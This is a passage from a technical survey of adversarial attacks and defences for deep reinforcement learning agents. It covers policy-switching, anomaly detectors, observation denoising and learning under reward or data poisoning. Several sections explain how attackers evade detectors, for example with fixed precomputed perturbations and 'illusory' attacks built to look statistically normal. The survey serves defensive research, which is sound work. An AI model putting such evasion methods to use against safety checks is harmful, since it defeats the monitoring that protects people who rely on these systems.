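Using a fixed set also has a limit, because some tasks need a very large one. Liu and colleagues construct a task with two states and two actions in which every set of fewer than 2^H policies has a gap of at least 1/4. The correct action depends on the state, and the attacker decides at each step whether to swap the two states in the agent's view. Each pattern of swaps has a policy that undoes it, but there are 2^H patterns over H steps, or 1,024 for H = 10. However, the gap they prove is only a quarter of one step's reward, or 2.5% of the maximum return for H = 10.

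For any δ above zero, the exact version of the search reaches a gap of at most δ after a finite number of policies. If the best next policy is unique in every round, it reaches a gap of zero with at most one more policy than the smallest possible set. The practical version has neither guarantee because it solves an easier problem approximately.

### Results on simulated robots

Liu and colleagues tested sets of five policies on four MuJoCo tasks. They report the median of 21 agents and, for learned attacks, the strongest of 108 trained attackers. The table gives the nominal return, then the return under PA-AD. The middle column shows results for EXP3 choosing among three older defences: ATLA-PPO, PA-ATLA-PPO and WocaR-PPO.

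| Task | WocaR-PPO alone | Three older defences with EXP3 | PROTECTED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 / 2,579 | 3,624 / 2,627 | 3,652 / 2,896 |
| Walker2d | 4,156 / 2,722 | 4,193 / 3,158 | 6,319 / 5,803 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,032 / 4,269 | 6,294 / 4,328 | 7,095 / 4,411 |
| Ant | 5,596 / 3,164 | 5,617 / 3,246 | 5,769 / 4,312 |

PROTECTED's return in Walker2d under PA-AD was more than twice that of WocaR-PPO. Its leads under attack of 317 points in Hopper and 142 in HalfCheetah are much less certain because the standard deviations are above 700. Adding EXP3 to the older defences helped only a little, so most of the improvement comes from having better policies to choose from. PROTECTED also led under random noise and two other attacks, except under SA-RL in HalfCheetah, where it earned 5,089 and WocaR-PPO earned 5,365.

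Surprisingly, PROTECTED also does better under the strongest attack, although it was designed for milder ones. Liu and colleagues suspect that worst-case training often gets stuck at a mediocre solution, whereas their search pushes each new policy to behave differently from the last. The best runs on two tasks fit this explanation. Under PA-AD, WocaR-PPO's best agent beat PROTECTED's best in Hopper (3,284 against 3,057) and narrowly in HalfCheetah (4,579 against 4,533), although WocaR-PPO's median agent did worse than PROTECTED's. The same comparison lists PROTECTED's Walker2d median as 4,239 instead of 5,803. The lower figure is probably a copying error, because WocaR-PPO's best run has exactly the same score and standard deviation.

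Three policies were enough to beat the older defences under PA-AD in these tasks, even though huge sets are needed in theory. Going from five to seven policies raised the return by less than 3%. Training took about twice as long as for PA-ATLA-PPO or WocaR-PPO.

Liu and colleagues ran their two intermittent attackers in Ant, using PA-AD. The periodic attacker had periods of 100 to 1,000 episodes, and the random attacker switched on or off with a probability of 0.2 to 0.8 every 50 episodes. PROTECTED had a higher average return than WocaR-PPO and PA-ATLA-PPO at every setting, and its probabilities of choosing each policy shifted noticeably as the attack started and stopped. But all of these attacks stay on or off for many episodes at a time. PROTECTED can't react to an attack that starts and ends within one episode, because it keeps the same policy until the episode ends.

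### How many episodes it takes

In *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) object to PROTECTED mainly because it needs repeated episodes. A self-driving car can't use a crash as feedback for the next trip. They retested PROTECTED with a single episode, which amounts to picking a policy from the set at random, and with ten episodes of adaptation. The table compares its returns under PA-AD with those of their own defence, A3B.

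| Task | PROTECTED, one episode | PROTECTED, ten episodes | A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,210 | 3,221 | 2,580 |
| Walker2d | 4,480 | 5,520 | 4,931 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,331 | 4,522 | 4,478 |
| Ant | 3,103 | 4,186 | 3,205 |

Ten episodes of adaptation raised the return by about a quarter in Walker2d and nearly doubled it in HalfCheetah, even though the regret bound is still uninformative at that point. Adaptation can be much faster than the theory guarantees, but it isn't reliable over so few episodes. Under a simpler attack designed to change the agent's action as much as possible at each step, the return in Walker2d was 3,410 after ten episodes, compared with 3,887 without adaptation.

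A3B had the higher return in the first episode on all four tasks. It trains a single policy to allow for the likelihood that its observation is false. It scores each possible true state near the observation by how much an attacker would gain from showing that observation in that state. The score is the change in the agent's action probabilities the false observation would cause, divided by the change the strongest attack from that state would cause. A softmax turns the scores into a belief about the true state. For example, if two candidate states score 1 and 0, the agent assigns them probabilities of 73% and 27%.

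Training then penalizes actions that look more rewarding in the observed state than they are on average across the states the agent believes it might be in. In the PPO version, the trained policy depends only on the current observation, so it learns nothing about the attacker it faces and can't improve over ten episodes as PROTECTED does. A3B is the better choice when the first episode matters most, and PROTECTED is better when the agent can survive a few bad episodes.

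### Attackers who expect the switching

An attacker may know that the agent switches and which policies it has. Liu and colleagues give this attacker the objective

min over ν, max over mixtures ω, of the average J(π, ν) for π drawn from ω.

The attacker assumes that the agent will eventually find the stored policy that does best against the attack, and looks for an attack that makes even this policy do badly. Training alternates between finding the best stored policy against the current attack and changing the attack to lower that policy's return. Existing methods such as SA-RL and PA-AD can do the second step. Liu and colleagues don't report separate results for this attacker.

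It also settles on one attack and keeps to it, while a patient attacker could exploit EXP3's long memory. Suppose there is no attack for 500 episodes, which puts A's expected total 30 × 500 = 15,000 points ahead of B's. If the attacker then strikes in every episode, B gains only 20 points per episode on A and needs 750 episodes to catch up. The agent could mostly run A, the worse policy under attack, during those 750 episodes without violating the regret bound, because A is still the best single policy over the whole period. The probabilities adapted faster in the Ant experiments, but those attacks followed a schedule that did not depend on the agent's probabilities.

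The bound also assumes that the attacker chooses an attack for the episode without knowing which policy was drawn. An attacker who can recognize the current policy from the way the robot moves violates this assumption.

One remedy for the long memory is to discount old evidence. *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction* (Panda and Guo, 2025) does this for drones that have to avoid moving obstacles. The drone has one undefended policy and four trained with an attacker controlling 10% to 40% of each action. It chooses among them by discounted Thompson sampling, which keeps a running count of each policy's successes and failures, draws a plausible success rate from each record and runs the policy with the highest draw. Before each update, the old counts are multiplied by 0.8, so a result from ten updates ago has 11% of its original weight.

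Panda and Guo score a policy by comparing its value estimates under attack with an undefended policy's estimates on clean observations, rather than by its return. A smaller shift gets a higher score. This gives feedback before an episode ends, but it requires both the clean and the attacked version of each observation. They have both because they simulate the attacks, whereas a drone in flight has only the observations it receives, which an attacker may have altered.

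The paper's measurements support storing more than one policy. The policy trained with 30% attacker control usually had the smallest shift, but the 20% policy did better at one intermediate attack strength. Against a gradient attack, switching raised the average reward by 50% and the number of conflict-free flights by about 5% to 10% compared with two older defences. Discounting made no significant difference to reward, although it led to safer flights when there were several obstacles. The paper also presents a proof that the drone's reward keeps improving under attack, but it differentiates both sides of an inequality, which isn't a valid step.

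### Adapting within an episode

An agent can respond sooner if it uses its own movements to rule out false observations. Suppose an attacker can shift a robot's reported position by one cell. The robot reads "cell 5", so it must be in cell 4, 5 or 6. It then moves one cell to the right, so it must now be in cell 5, 6 or 7. If it reads "cell 5" again, only cells 5 and 6 fit both readings. The robot can then choose the action with the best worst-case value across those two cells.

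Belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning assumes the worst both when it chooses actions and when it learns its action-values. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, tested these two uses of pessimism separately. On a small grid task, pessimism in the learning target helped less than pessimism in choosing actions, and training on attacked data with an ordinary target did about as well as standard Q-learning. The main protection therefore comes from choosing actions cautiously during deployment, which also takes the most computation because the agent has to search the possible states before every decision.

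Meta-learning instead trains the agent to adapt quickly. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) describes a version for drones that treats each attack strength as a separate task. Training looks for starting weights that give good results on any of these tasks after a short round of further learning.

### When the rewards are false too

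EXP3 needs the true reward of each episode. This is easy to get in a simulator, but a real robot that is rewarded for speed may have to estimate its speed from the same sensors that the attacker is falsifying. If the attacker makes the rewards of bad episodes look high, EXP3 will favour the wrong policy.

*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2025) presents AT-DPT, a method for this situation that trains a transformer to choose the next action from the history of actions and rewards. The transformer adapts after every step without changing its weights. In training, it faces many different tasks, each with its own attacker that learns to falsify the rewards, while an oracle supplies the correct action.

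The main test is a bandit problem with five options and 500 steps. Each option's average true reward is between 0 and 1, and the attacker can falsify 40% of the rewards. The shifts it applies to the five options form a vector whose length can be at most about 3. An attacker that applies the whole shift to one option moves that option's average by 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, which is enough to make the worst option look like the best. The table gives the regret over 500 steps; choosing at random would give a regret of about 167. Each algorithm faces attackers trained against it.

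| Algorithm | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 94.3 |
| UCB | 16.0 | 88.1 |
| UCB designed for corrupted rewards | 15.8 | 82.5 |
| AT-DPT | 13.0 | 24.2 |

UCB picks the option with the highest optimistic estimate. The comparison doesn't include EXP3. Sasnauskas and colleagues think AT-DPT does better partly because it has learned which rewards are plausible, so an attacker gains little from implausible ones. The protection therefore depends on the real task resembling the training tasks. In a 3D navigation task with camera images, AT-DPT earned 104.8 under attack and a PPO agent with 100 episodes of practice earned 83.5. Without an attack, AT-DPT earned 112.7 and PPO earned 123.5.

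AT-DPT agents performed worse when they faced a different kind of attacker from the one they had trained against. The regret of an agent trained on simpler attackers rose to 88.1 against an attacker who adjusted the false rewards to the agent's past behaviour. Training against this attacker reduced regret to 37.1, but raised regret without an attack from 13.8 to 21.3.

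## Detecting an attack and repairing what the agent sees

An agent that switches policies according to their returns needs several episodes and trustworthy rewards. A detector can respond within an episode and doesn't need rewards, because it checks what the agent sees or does for signs of tampering. At each step, it scores how unusual the latest observation or action is and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The agent then repairs the observation, changes to a more cautious policy or stops. Detectors can also use other signals, such as the advantage, which Havens and colleagues use. Backdoors need other methods because the flaw is in the policy itself.

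### Comparing a frame with a prediction

*Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a detector that predicts the current video frame from the last few frames and actions. The policy runs on both the predicted frame and the received one, and the detector adds up the absolute differences in action probabilities. Suppose the robot at the junction would turn left with probability 0.98 given the predicted frame but 0.10 given the received one. The score is 0.88 + 0.88 = 1.76, out of a possible 2. If the score is above the threshold, the robot acts on the predicted frame instead.

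Lin and colleagues trained the predictor on a million frames of ordinary play from each of five Atari games, so the defence needs no examples of attacks. The defence detected three kinds of attack better than methods designed for single images, and agents kept good scores even when many steps were under attack. Detection was much worse with a less accurate predictor, which makes the method hard to use outside controlled settings. The attackers in these tests didn't know about the defence. Lin and colleagues argue that an attacker who did know would also have to corrupt earlier frames, and would be easier to detect.

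Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, found a simpler way to evade visual foresight. They computed fixed patterns in advance and added them to every frame, which takes 0.027 milliseconds. When a DQN agent playing Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, was attacked with the fast gradient sign method, visual foresight raised its score from −21 to 21. Against one fixed pattern it raised the score only to 0.7, and against another the score stayed at −21. Because a fixed pattern is in all the earlier frames, the predictor also receives it and may reproduce it in the predicted frame.

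### Unusual sequences of actions

Tekgul and Marchal proposed a detector called AD3 (action distribution divergence detector), which tracks how often each action follows another and does not use the observations. Suppose a robot that has just moved left normally moves left again 90% of the time. If it has done so 85% of the time in the current episode, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, is 0.01. If an attack has reduced this to 50%, the divergence is 0.51.

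AD3 learns the normal frequencies from 12 episodes and sets its threshold from 24 more. It has to wait at the start of each episode because frequencies based on a few actions are unreliable. In Pong, where it waits 400 steps, it detected all five attacks on three types of agent without a false alarm. In Freeway it missed some attacks, including one on a PPO agent that it missed in half of the episodes. Some of these attacks were hard to detect because they changed only 20% to 30% of the agent's actions.

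In Breakout, an attacked episode can end after 112 steps, so AD3 worked best when it waited only 60 steps. By then the frequencies often hadn't settled, and the detector raised false alarms. For the DQN agent, AD3's precision (the share of alarms that are real) was 0.7 for four of the attacks. For the fifth it was 0.2, and AD3 also missed 80% of those attacks. These figures may be optimistic for unknown attacks, because Tekgul and Marchal chose the settings that best separated attacked from normal episodes.

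An attacker who knows about AD3 can attack fewer steps. Tekgul and Marchal point out that this also reduces the damage, but strategically timed attacks on other Atari agents did as much damage by attacking a quarter of the steps as by attacking all of them.

### Unlikely observations

A false observation may also show a movement that the agent's last action is unlikely to have caused. In *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Policies Through Density Estimation*, Villanueva, Villacañas and colleagues record every transition (state, action, next state and reward) in 500 normal episodes. Their detector raises an alarm if a new transition lies in a sparser region than any recorded one. They repair the next state by averaging the next states of recorded transitions with a similar state, action and reward.

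The first experiment tested detection alone by replacing each flagged state with the true one. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, one of the density methods made practically no mistakes. When flagged states were replaced with the repair method's output instead, the same density method recovered nearly all the lost performance under two attacks, but under a third the agent did slightly worse than with no defence. The third attack strikes many times in a row. Each repaired state is slightly wrong, and the detector uses it to judge the next transition, so the errors build up until detection fails. The attacks added random noise, so a carefully chosen perturbation might do more harm.

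In *Detecting Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues trained 11 standard anomaly detectors on the internal activations of a simulated car's policy network during normal driving. Nine of them separated attacked from normal samples almost perfectly at the largest perturbation size. An alarm made the car stop in the emergency lane, and crashes under attack became much rarer.

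However, the detector's threshold allowed false alarms on 10% of normal samples, and it is meant to check every step. If false alarms were independent, only 0.9⁴⁰ = 1.5% of normal 40-step episodes would pass without one. Alarms at neighbouring steps are probably related, so the true share should be higher. A car that often stops unnecessarily will also have few crashes, and Pintor and colleagues don't report how often their car did this in normal driving.

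### Detect-and-denoise

*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) combines a detector with a denoiser that repairs altered observations. Both are autoencoders with memory, networks that compress a sequence of observations and then reconstruct it. The detector trains only on normal sequences, so it reconstructs normal readings well and altered ones badly. If any reading differs from its reconstruction by more than a threshold, the detector raises an alarm and the policy receives the denoiser's output instead of the original observation.

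The denoiser learns to recover true observations from perturbed ones. Xiong and colleagues make the perturbed examples by running attacks on recorded data, so the robot never has to act under attack and risk a fall. The policy itself doesn't change. They tested the defence against four attacks:

- The opposite attack changes the policy's action as much as possible.
- The Q-function attack leads the policy to an action with a low estimated value.
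- The optimal attack is a learned attacker like SA-RL.
- The enchanting attack plans a harmful series of actions and finds false observations that induce them.

The denoiser trained only on the opposite and Q-function attacks. The attackers struck when the agent's estimated value was low, for example when a robot was about to fall. The table gives the lowest return under the four attacks.

| Task | PPO | PPO, defended | ATLA | TD3 | TD3, defended |
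|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 217 | 2,615 | 1,761 | 267 | 2,219 |
| Walker2d | −38 | 1,393 | 1,430 | 187 | 4,005 |
| HalfCheetah | 274 | 3,765 | 4,617 | 1,017 | 8,174 |
| Ant | −351 | 1,042 | 3,765 | −893 | 2,137 |
| Humanoid | 396 | 1,695 | 2,719 | 420 | 4,042 |

Without an attack, the defended agents kept between 91% and 100% of their original return. Under attack, they beat ATLA in five of ten comparisons, and Xiong and colleagues call the performance comparable. But ATLA agents train with PPO, and the defended PPO agents beat them only in Hopper. TD3 agents had the other wins, which may partly reflect the different algorithm.

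An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence, targets the denoiser and policy together while trying to keep the detector's score low. At worst, this cut the defended return by a further 28%, for the TD3 agent in Ant under the opposite attack. In 23 of the 40 combinations of agent and attack, the return rose instead, by as much as 63%. Knowing the defence can't weaken an ideal attacker, so the search for attacks was poor in many cases, as in the tests of coupled attacks, and a better search might reduce the return by more than 28%. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the random numbers inside both autoencoders make the search harder.

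### Repairing every observation

An agent can also do without a detector and clean every observation. Luu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning*, show that the return lost to an attack is at most a constant times

the largest distance between T(s) and T(ŝ),

where T is the cleaning step, s a true state and ŝ a false version of it within the perturbation budget. A defender can train a denoiser to bring T(ŝ) back to s, or train and run the policy on coarse observations, so that s and ŝ usually look the same.

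Rounding is the simplest example of the coarse approach. If a sensor rounds to the nearest 0.5, changing a reading from 1.1 to 1.2 has no effect, because both become 1.0. But changing a reading from 1.2 to 1.3 moves the rounded value from 1.0 to 1.5, so rounding turns an error of 0.1 into one of 0.5. Rounding removes many perturbations, but it doesn't improve the worst case unless the agent avoids states near the rounding boundaries. Luu and colleagues had the most success with vector quantization, which replaces observations with the closest entries from a limited set.

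Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, average three cleaned versions of each observation. One has random noise added, one comes from an autoencoder, and one keeps only the main patterns of variation in normal data (principal component analysis, or PCA). They tested this defense on a DQN driving agent over 100 episodes in each of two scenarios.

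| Condition | Highway: reward / collision rate | Merging: reward / collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 30.63 / 0.03 | 11.93 / 0.01 |
| Attack, no repair | 5.87 / 0.50 | 2.90 / 0.69 |
| Attack, PCA only | 7.15 / 0.26 | 8.07 / 0.39 |
| Attack, average of all three | 18.38 / 0.09 | 11.49 / 0.02 |

PCA had the highest reward of the three single repairs, but averaging their outputs did far better. This is a little surprising, because adding random noise leaves the attacker's perturbation in place, so about a third of it remains in the average even if the other two repairs are perfect. The only attack tested was the fast gradient sign method, aimed at the policy without the repairs. Mohan and colleagues don't report how averaging affects an unattacked agent, which matters because the repair is always on.

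Diffusion models are a more powerful way to clean an observation. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced the approach for image classifiers. It adds a little random noise to the image to mask the perturbation, then removes noise step by step with a model trained on clean images. The defender doesn't have to retrain the classifier or know the attack.

*Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) uses a diffusion model to repair what an agent observes. The model learns from states visited in clean episodes, then turns each observation into a set of plausible true states. The agent chooses a cautious action given that set. The standard model runs slowly, which is a problem for real-time control, so the paper also tests a second model with a different balance between speed and robustness. Strong results against ordinary attacks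 may not hold against attacks designed for the defence, since *DiffAttack* (2023) broke diffusion-based image defences with such an attack. The repair also relies on false states looking unlike real ones, so the model has no basis for correcting a false state that could easily have occurred.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1% of episodes are under attack, and a detector catches 95% of these but also raises an alarm in 5% of normal episodes. In 10,000 episodes, there are 100 attacks and 95 correct alarms. The 9,900 normal episodes produce 495 false alarms. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16%, are real. In general, if q is the share of attacked episodes, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the precision is

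q·d / (q·d + (1 − q)·f).

For half of the alarms to be real at q = 1%, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1%.

Precision measured on a test with equal numbers of normal and attacked episodes can greatly overstate precision when attacks are rare. In Breakout, AD3 had a precision of 0.7 and a detection rate of 100%. If half the test episodes were normal, about 43% of the normal ones must have raised false alarms. At the same detection and false alarm rates, precision would be about 2% if only 1% of episodes were attacked.

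How much this matters depends on how the agent responds to an alarm. With 495 false alarms for every 95 real ones, responding is worthwhile only if it saves more than 5.2 times as much in an attacked episode as it loses in a normal one. Detect-and-denoise can meet this condition easily, because a false alarm only replaces a true observation with a close approximation. Its detectors wrongly flagged up to 5% of normal observations, yet the agents lost little return. Stopping a car on a motorway is far more disruptive, and an attacker could easily force the stop by setting off the alarm on purpose.

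### The damage done before an alarm

A detector can reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence. A common rule called CUSUM (cumulative sum) keeps a running total

S ← max(0, S + score − allowance)

and raises an alarm when S passes a threshold. Suppose the average score is 1 in normal steps and 2 in attacked ones, and the allowance is 1.5. The total tends to fall back to 0 in normal operation and rises by about 0.5 per step under attack. A threshold of 5 therefore takes about 10 attacked steps to reach, and a threshold of 10 takes about 20. The higher threshold causes fewer false alarms, because chance alone has to produce a longer run of high scores.

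Whether 20 steps is too long depends on the task. In the jamming tests by Haroon and colleagues, a block of 30 steps usually crashed the pendulum, so an alarm after 10 steps would often come in time, but one after 20 would leave little time to recover.

AD3's 400-step wait in Pong is about 27 seconds of play. Tekgul and Marchal let the agent suspend the game when AD3 raises an alarm. At ε = 0.02, a DQN agent with SA-Reg lost 90% to 100% of its games under attack, while the agent with AD3 lost none, because every alarm came before the opponent had scored 21 points. However, Tekgul and Marchal count a suspended game as not lost whatever the score, and few real tasks let an agent stop partway through.

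### Attacks built to look normal

In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) ask how much harm an attacker can do without leaving statistical evidence. Their attacker minimizes the agent's return while keeping the KL divergence between normal and attacked sequences of observations and actions below a limit. If the divergence is zero, the attack is a perfect illusory attack, and no detector that relies on these sequences can do better than guessing.

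Consider a one-step task that starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 and in state 2 with probability 2/3. The correct action earns 2 points in state 1 and 0.5 in state 2, and a wrong action earns nothing. An unattacked agent averages 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 point. An attacker who always swaps the two states reduces this to 0, but the agent can detect the attack because it sees state 1 twice as often as state 2, rather than half as often. A perfect illusory attacker always shows state 1 as state 2, and shows state 2 as state 1 half the time. The agent still sees state 1 in a third of episodes, so nothing looks wrong. But it acts correctly only when state 2 is shown unchanged, which happens in a third of episodes, so it averages 1/6 of a point.

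Franzmeyer and colleagues built a perfect attack on simulated robots by showing the agent a mirror image of its starting position and then simulating how that false robot would respond to each action. The agent sees entirely realistic movement that has little to do with what its actual body is doing. They also trained illusory attackers with a perturbation budget and a small allowed divergence. The agents used a CUSUM detector set to raise false alarms in 3% of normal episodes. The table gives returns at the larger of two budgets, except for the perfect attack, which has no budget.

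| Task | No attack | Ordinary learned attack | Trained illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 9 | 11 | 30 |
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,387 | −980 | −1,205 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | −1,644 | −241 | 6 |
| Hopper | 958 | −762 | −261 | 679 |

The detector caught the ordinary attack in at least 95% of episodes. Under either kind of illusory attack, it raised an alarm in no more than 4% of episodes, which is about its false alarm rate. Ten students who watched short videos of CartPole and Pendulum were no better at spotting the trained illusory attack. They found 32% of those videos suspicious, compared with 34% of normal videos and 81% of videos under the ordinary attack.

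Results in some tasks suggest that a detector is useful even against attacks it can't catch, because having to look normal restricts the attacker. In HalfCheetah, the ordinary attack made the robot run backwards, while the perfect attack only brought it to a halt, although a car that halts in traffic may be as dangerous as one that reverses. In Hopper, the agent kept 71% of its return under the perfect attack. But in CartPole the restriction made almost no difference. Other undetectable attacks might also do more harm than the mirror-image attack.

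Imperfect illusory attacks leave small traces that a detector could add up over many episodes. In HalfCheetah, for example, the detector raised no alarms under the trained illusory attack but raised them in 3.1% of normal episodes. The chance of 100 normal episodes passing without a false alarm is only about 4%, so a long run without alarms would be suspicious.

Perfect attacks leave no such trace, but they require the attacker to control everything the agent observes and to simulate its physics accurately. A single sensor the attacker can't reach could expose the attack, because its readings would follow the real robot instead of the simulated one. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore recommend securing the sensors and their connections as well as building better detectors.

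## Learning from rewards and data that may be corrupted

The detectors and denoisers described so far learned what normal operation looks like from clean data. An agent that is still learning may have no clean data, because an attacker can falsify the rewards and transitions it learns from. A detector won't help after deployment, because the observations are accurate by then and the agent is doing what it learned to do.

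### How false records change a decision

Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between action A, with an average reward of 0.50, and action B, with an average of 0.55. All rewards lie between 0 and 1. If an attacker replaces the reward with 0 in 10% of B's trials, B's recorded average falls to 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495 and the agent settles on A. An attacker who also replaces some of A's rewards with 1 needs to alter only about 5% of the trials of each action. More data doesn't correct the error, because the averages converge to the false values. If rewards have no limits, one altered reward can be enough, because a single reward of −100 among 1,000 trials lowers the average by about 0.1.

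A brief attack can also have a lasting effect. After a few hundred misleading trials, an agent that mostly takes the action that looks best may hardly try B again, and so may never collect the true rewards that would correct its mistake. Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, warn that corruption in the first episodes, when standard algorithms explore, can permanently damage these algorithms.

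False transitions distort an action's estimated value by changing which next state's value is counted. For the robot at the junction, turning left gives a reward of −1 and leads to a state worth 8, so it is worth −1 + 0.9·8 = 6.2. Suppose the right-hand corridor now leads to a second dock, and turning right is worth 5. If a share p of the records for left falsely show the episode ending after the first move, the estimate for left becomes −1 + 7.2·(1 − p). Once p exceeds one sixth, this estimate is below 5 and turning right looks better, even though every recorded reward is true.

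### Regret when the amount of corruption is unknown

Theorists call the total amount of tampering during learning the corruption level, C, and measure its effect by the regret over T episodes. Without corruption, the regret of good algorithms grows roughly as √T. The basic results are for tabular tasks, in which the agent can list every state and action.

Lykouris and colleagues define C as the number of corrupted episodes. Before each episode, the attacker sees the agent's policy, including its probabilities, and decides whether to replace the rewards and transitions. Their algorithm isn't given C, and its regret is roughly (1 + C)·√T + C².

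The algorithm runs several learners in parallel, and each keeps a different share of the episodes. If 50 episodes are corrupted (C = 50), a learner that keeps one episode in 64 will have less than one corrupted episode in its data on average. Its data can therefore be used to correct learners that keep more, by limiting them to actions that could still be the best. But with so little data, it takes much longer to rule out a bad action, and the learners with more corrupted data can keep choosing that action in the meantime, which is why C multiplies √T.

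*Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) removed the multiplication and achieved a regret bound of √T + C², but its algorithm is too slow to be practical. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) then achieved √T + C with an efficient algorithm that doesn't need to know C. No algorithm can improve on this bound in the worst case, except by constant or logarithmic factors. The table gives each bound for T = 10,000, ignoring constants, along with another earlier bound that Wei and colleagues list. Returns lie between 0 and 1, so regret can't exceed 10,000.

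| Regret bound | C = 0 | C = 50 | C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1 + C)·√T + C² | 100 | 7,600 | 20,100 |
| √T + C² | 100 | 2,600 | 10,100 |
| √((1 + C)·T) | 100 | 714 | 1,005 |
| √T + C | 100 | 150 | 200 |

With 50 corrupted episodes out of 10,000, the oldest bound limits the agent's loss to 76% of the maximum return, and the newest limits it to 1.5%. With 100 corrupted episodes, the first two bounds are uninformative.

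This comparison needs care because Wei and colleagues define C differently, as the total size of the changes across all episodes. If the attacker alters only rewards, an episode adds at most 1, so 50 corrupted episodes give a C of at most 50 by either definition. An episode with false transitions can add up to 2H, where H is the number of steps. With H = 10, 50 such episodes could give C = 1,000 and a bound of 1,100. But a change of 0.005 in every episode gives C = 50 by Wei and colleagues' definition and 10,000 by the older one. Lykouris and colleagues also use T for the number of steps, which changes their bound only by a factor that depends on H.

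For S states and A actions, the bound of Wei and colleagues is roughly √(SAT) + S²A + SA·C. With 20 states, 2 actions, T = 10,000 and C = 50, this gives 632 + 800 + 2,000, or about 3,400, before further factors for H and logarithms. The 150 given by √T + C is therefore not a prediction for any actual task, although the bound does improve how regret depends on C.

### Running a learner for each guess of C

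Wei and colleagues start from existing algorithms that need an upper limit on C as an input. A learner with a high limit is robust but learns slowly, while a learner with a low limit is fast but easily misled. Their method runs several of them together:

1. Set the lowest limit near √T, which is 100 for T = 10,000, or 128 as a power of two. Lower limits would gain little, because learning costs about √T anyway. Double the limit for each further learner.
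2. Pick one learner at random for each episode. The learner with limit 128 runs about half the time, the one with limit 256 a quarter of the time, and so on. A learner that runs in a quarter of the episodes meets about a quarter of the corruption, so each learner has to withstand only about 64.
3. Divide each learner's total reward by its share of the episodes, to estimate what it would have earned by running every time.
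4. If a learner falls behind one with a higher limit by more than chance and its own regret guarantee can explain, the lowest limit must be too low. Remove that limit and start again with the next.

Suppose that after 4,000 episodes the learner with limit 128 has earned a total of 1,000 points in half of them, and the learner with limit 256 has earned 700 in a quarter. Scaling these totals up to all 4,000 episodes gives estimates of 2,000 and 2,800, a gap of 800. If chance and the guarantee could explain a gap of at most 600, the true C must be above 128.

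When C is 50, the lowest limit is already correct and the test will almost never remove it. When C is 600, the method restarts at most three times before it reaches a limit of 1,024. Because the limits double, these restarts add only logarithmic factors to the regret.

A robot has far too many states to list in a table. For tasks in which rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features, the computationally efficient version of the method has a regret of about √((1 + C)·T). Wei and colleagues also have an algorithm that reaches √T + C for these tasks, but it takes an impractical amount of computation. None of these guarantees covers an agent based on a neural network.

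### When a fixed share of the data is false

An attacker who corrupts 1% of episodes makes C grow with T, so even the best bound allows a loss in every episode, however long the agent learns. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) prove in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* that some permanent loss is unavoidable. If a share c of episodes is corrupted, then for every algorithm there is a task in which, with probability at least 1/4, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at least c / (2(1 − γ)). With c = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this minimum loss is 0.5 points out of a possible 100. The proof uses two tasks that have no good policy in common and an attacker who makes one look like the other. The attacker in this setting is stronger than the one in Lykouris and colleagues' model because it can see the agent's action before falsifying the result.

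Filtered policy gradient filters each batch of episodes before the policy update, which normally fits a linear model to the returns in the batch. The filter calculates how strongly each sample pulls on that fit and finds the direction in which the pulls differ most. If the spread in that direction is suspiciously large, the filter removes the samples that pull hardest, fits the model again and repeats. The filter doesn't require the value of c.

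Zhang and colleagues tested a neural-network version on six MuJoCo tasks with 1% of episodes corrupted. The attacker reversed the sign of the rewards and multiplied them by whichever factor between 1 and 64 did the most damage. An undefended agent trained with TRPO, an algorithm closely related to PPO, failed completely on all six tasks. With or without an attack, the filtered version did about as well as TRPO did without one.

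With a factor of 64, the average reported reward is still 0.99 − 0.64 = 0.35 times the true one. Its sign is still correct, so TRPO probably failed because a few huge values outweighed everything else in the batch. With a factor of 100, the average becomes −0.01 times the true reward, and a HalfCheetah agent learned to run backwards. In Humanoid, factors of 1, 2 and 4 did little harm even to TRPO, and the filter caught larger ones more easily. An attacker who reverses rewards therefore has few good options, but this is a simple attack, and a learned one might find false records that do harm without standing out.

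The theory behind the filter guarantees much less than these results show. Even if false rewards must stay between 0 and 1, the upper bound on the loss in a tabular task is roughly √(A·c / (1 − γ)⁵) under ideal conditions, where A is the number of actions, c is the fraction of corrupted episodes and γ is the discount factor. With two actions and γ = 0.9, no policy can earn more than 10 points, so the bound is informative only if fewer than one episode in 2,000 is corrupted. The guarantee for unlimited false rewards is weaker still.

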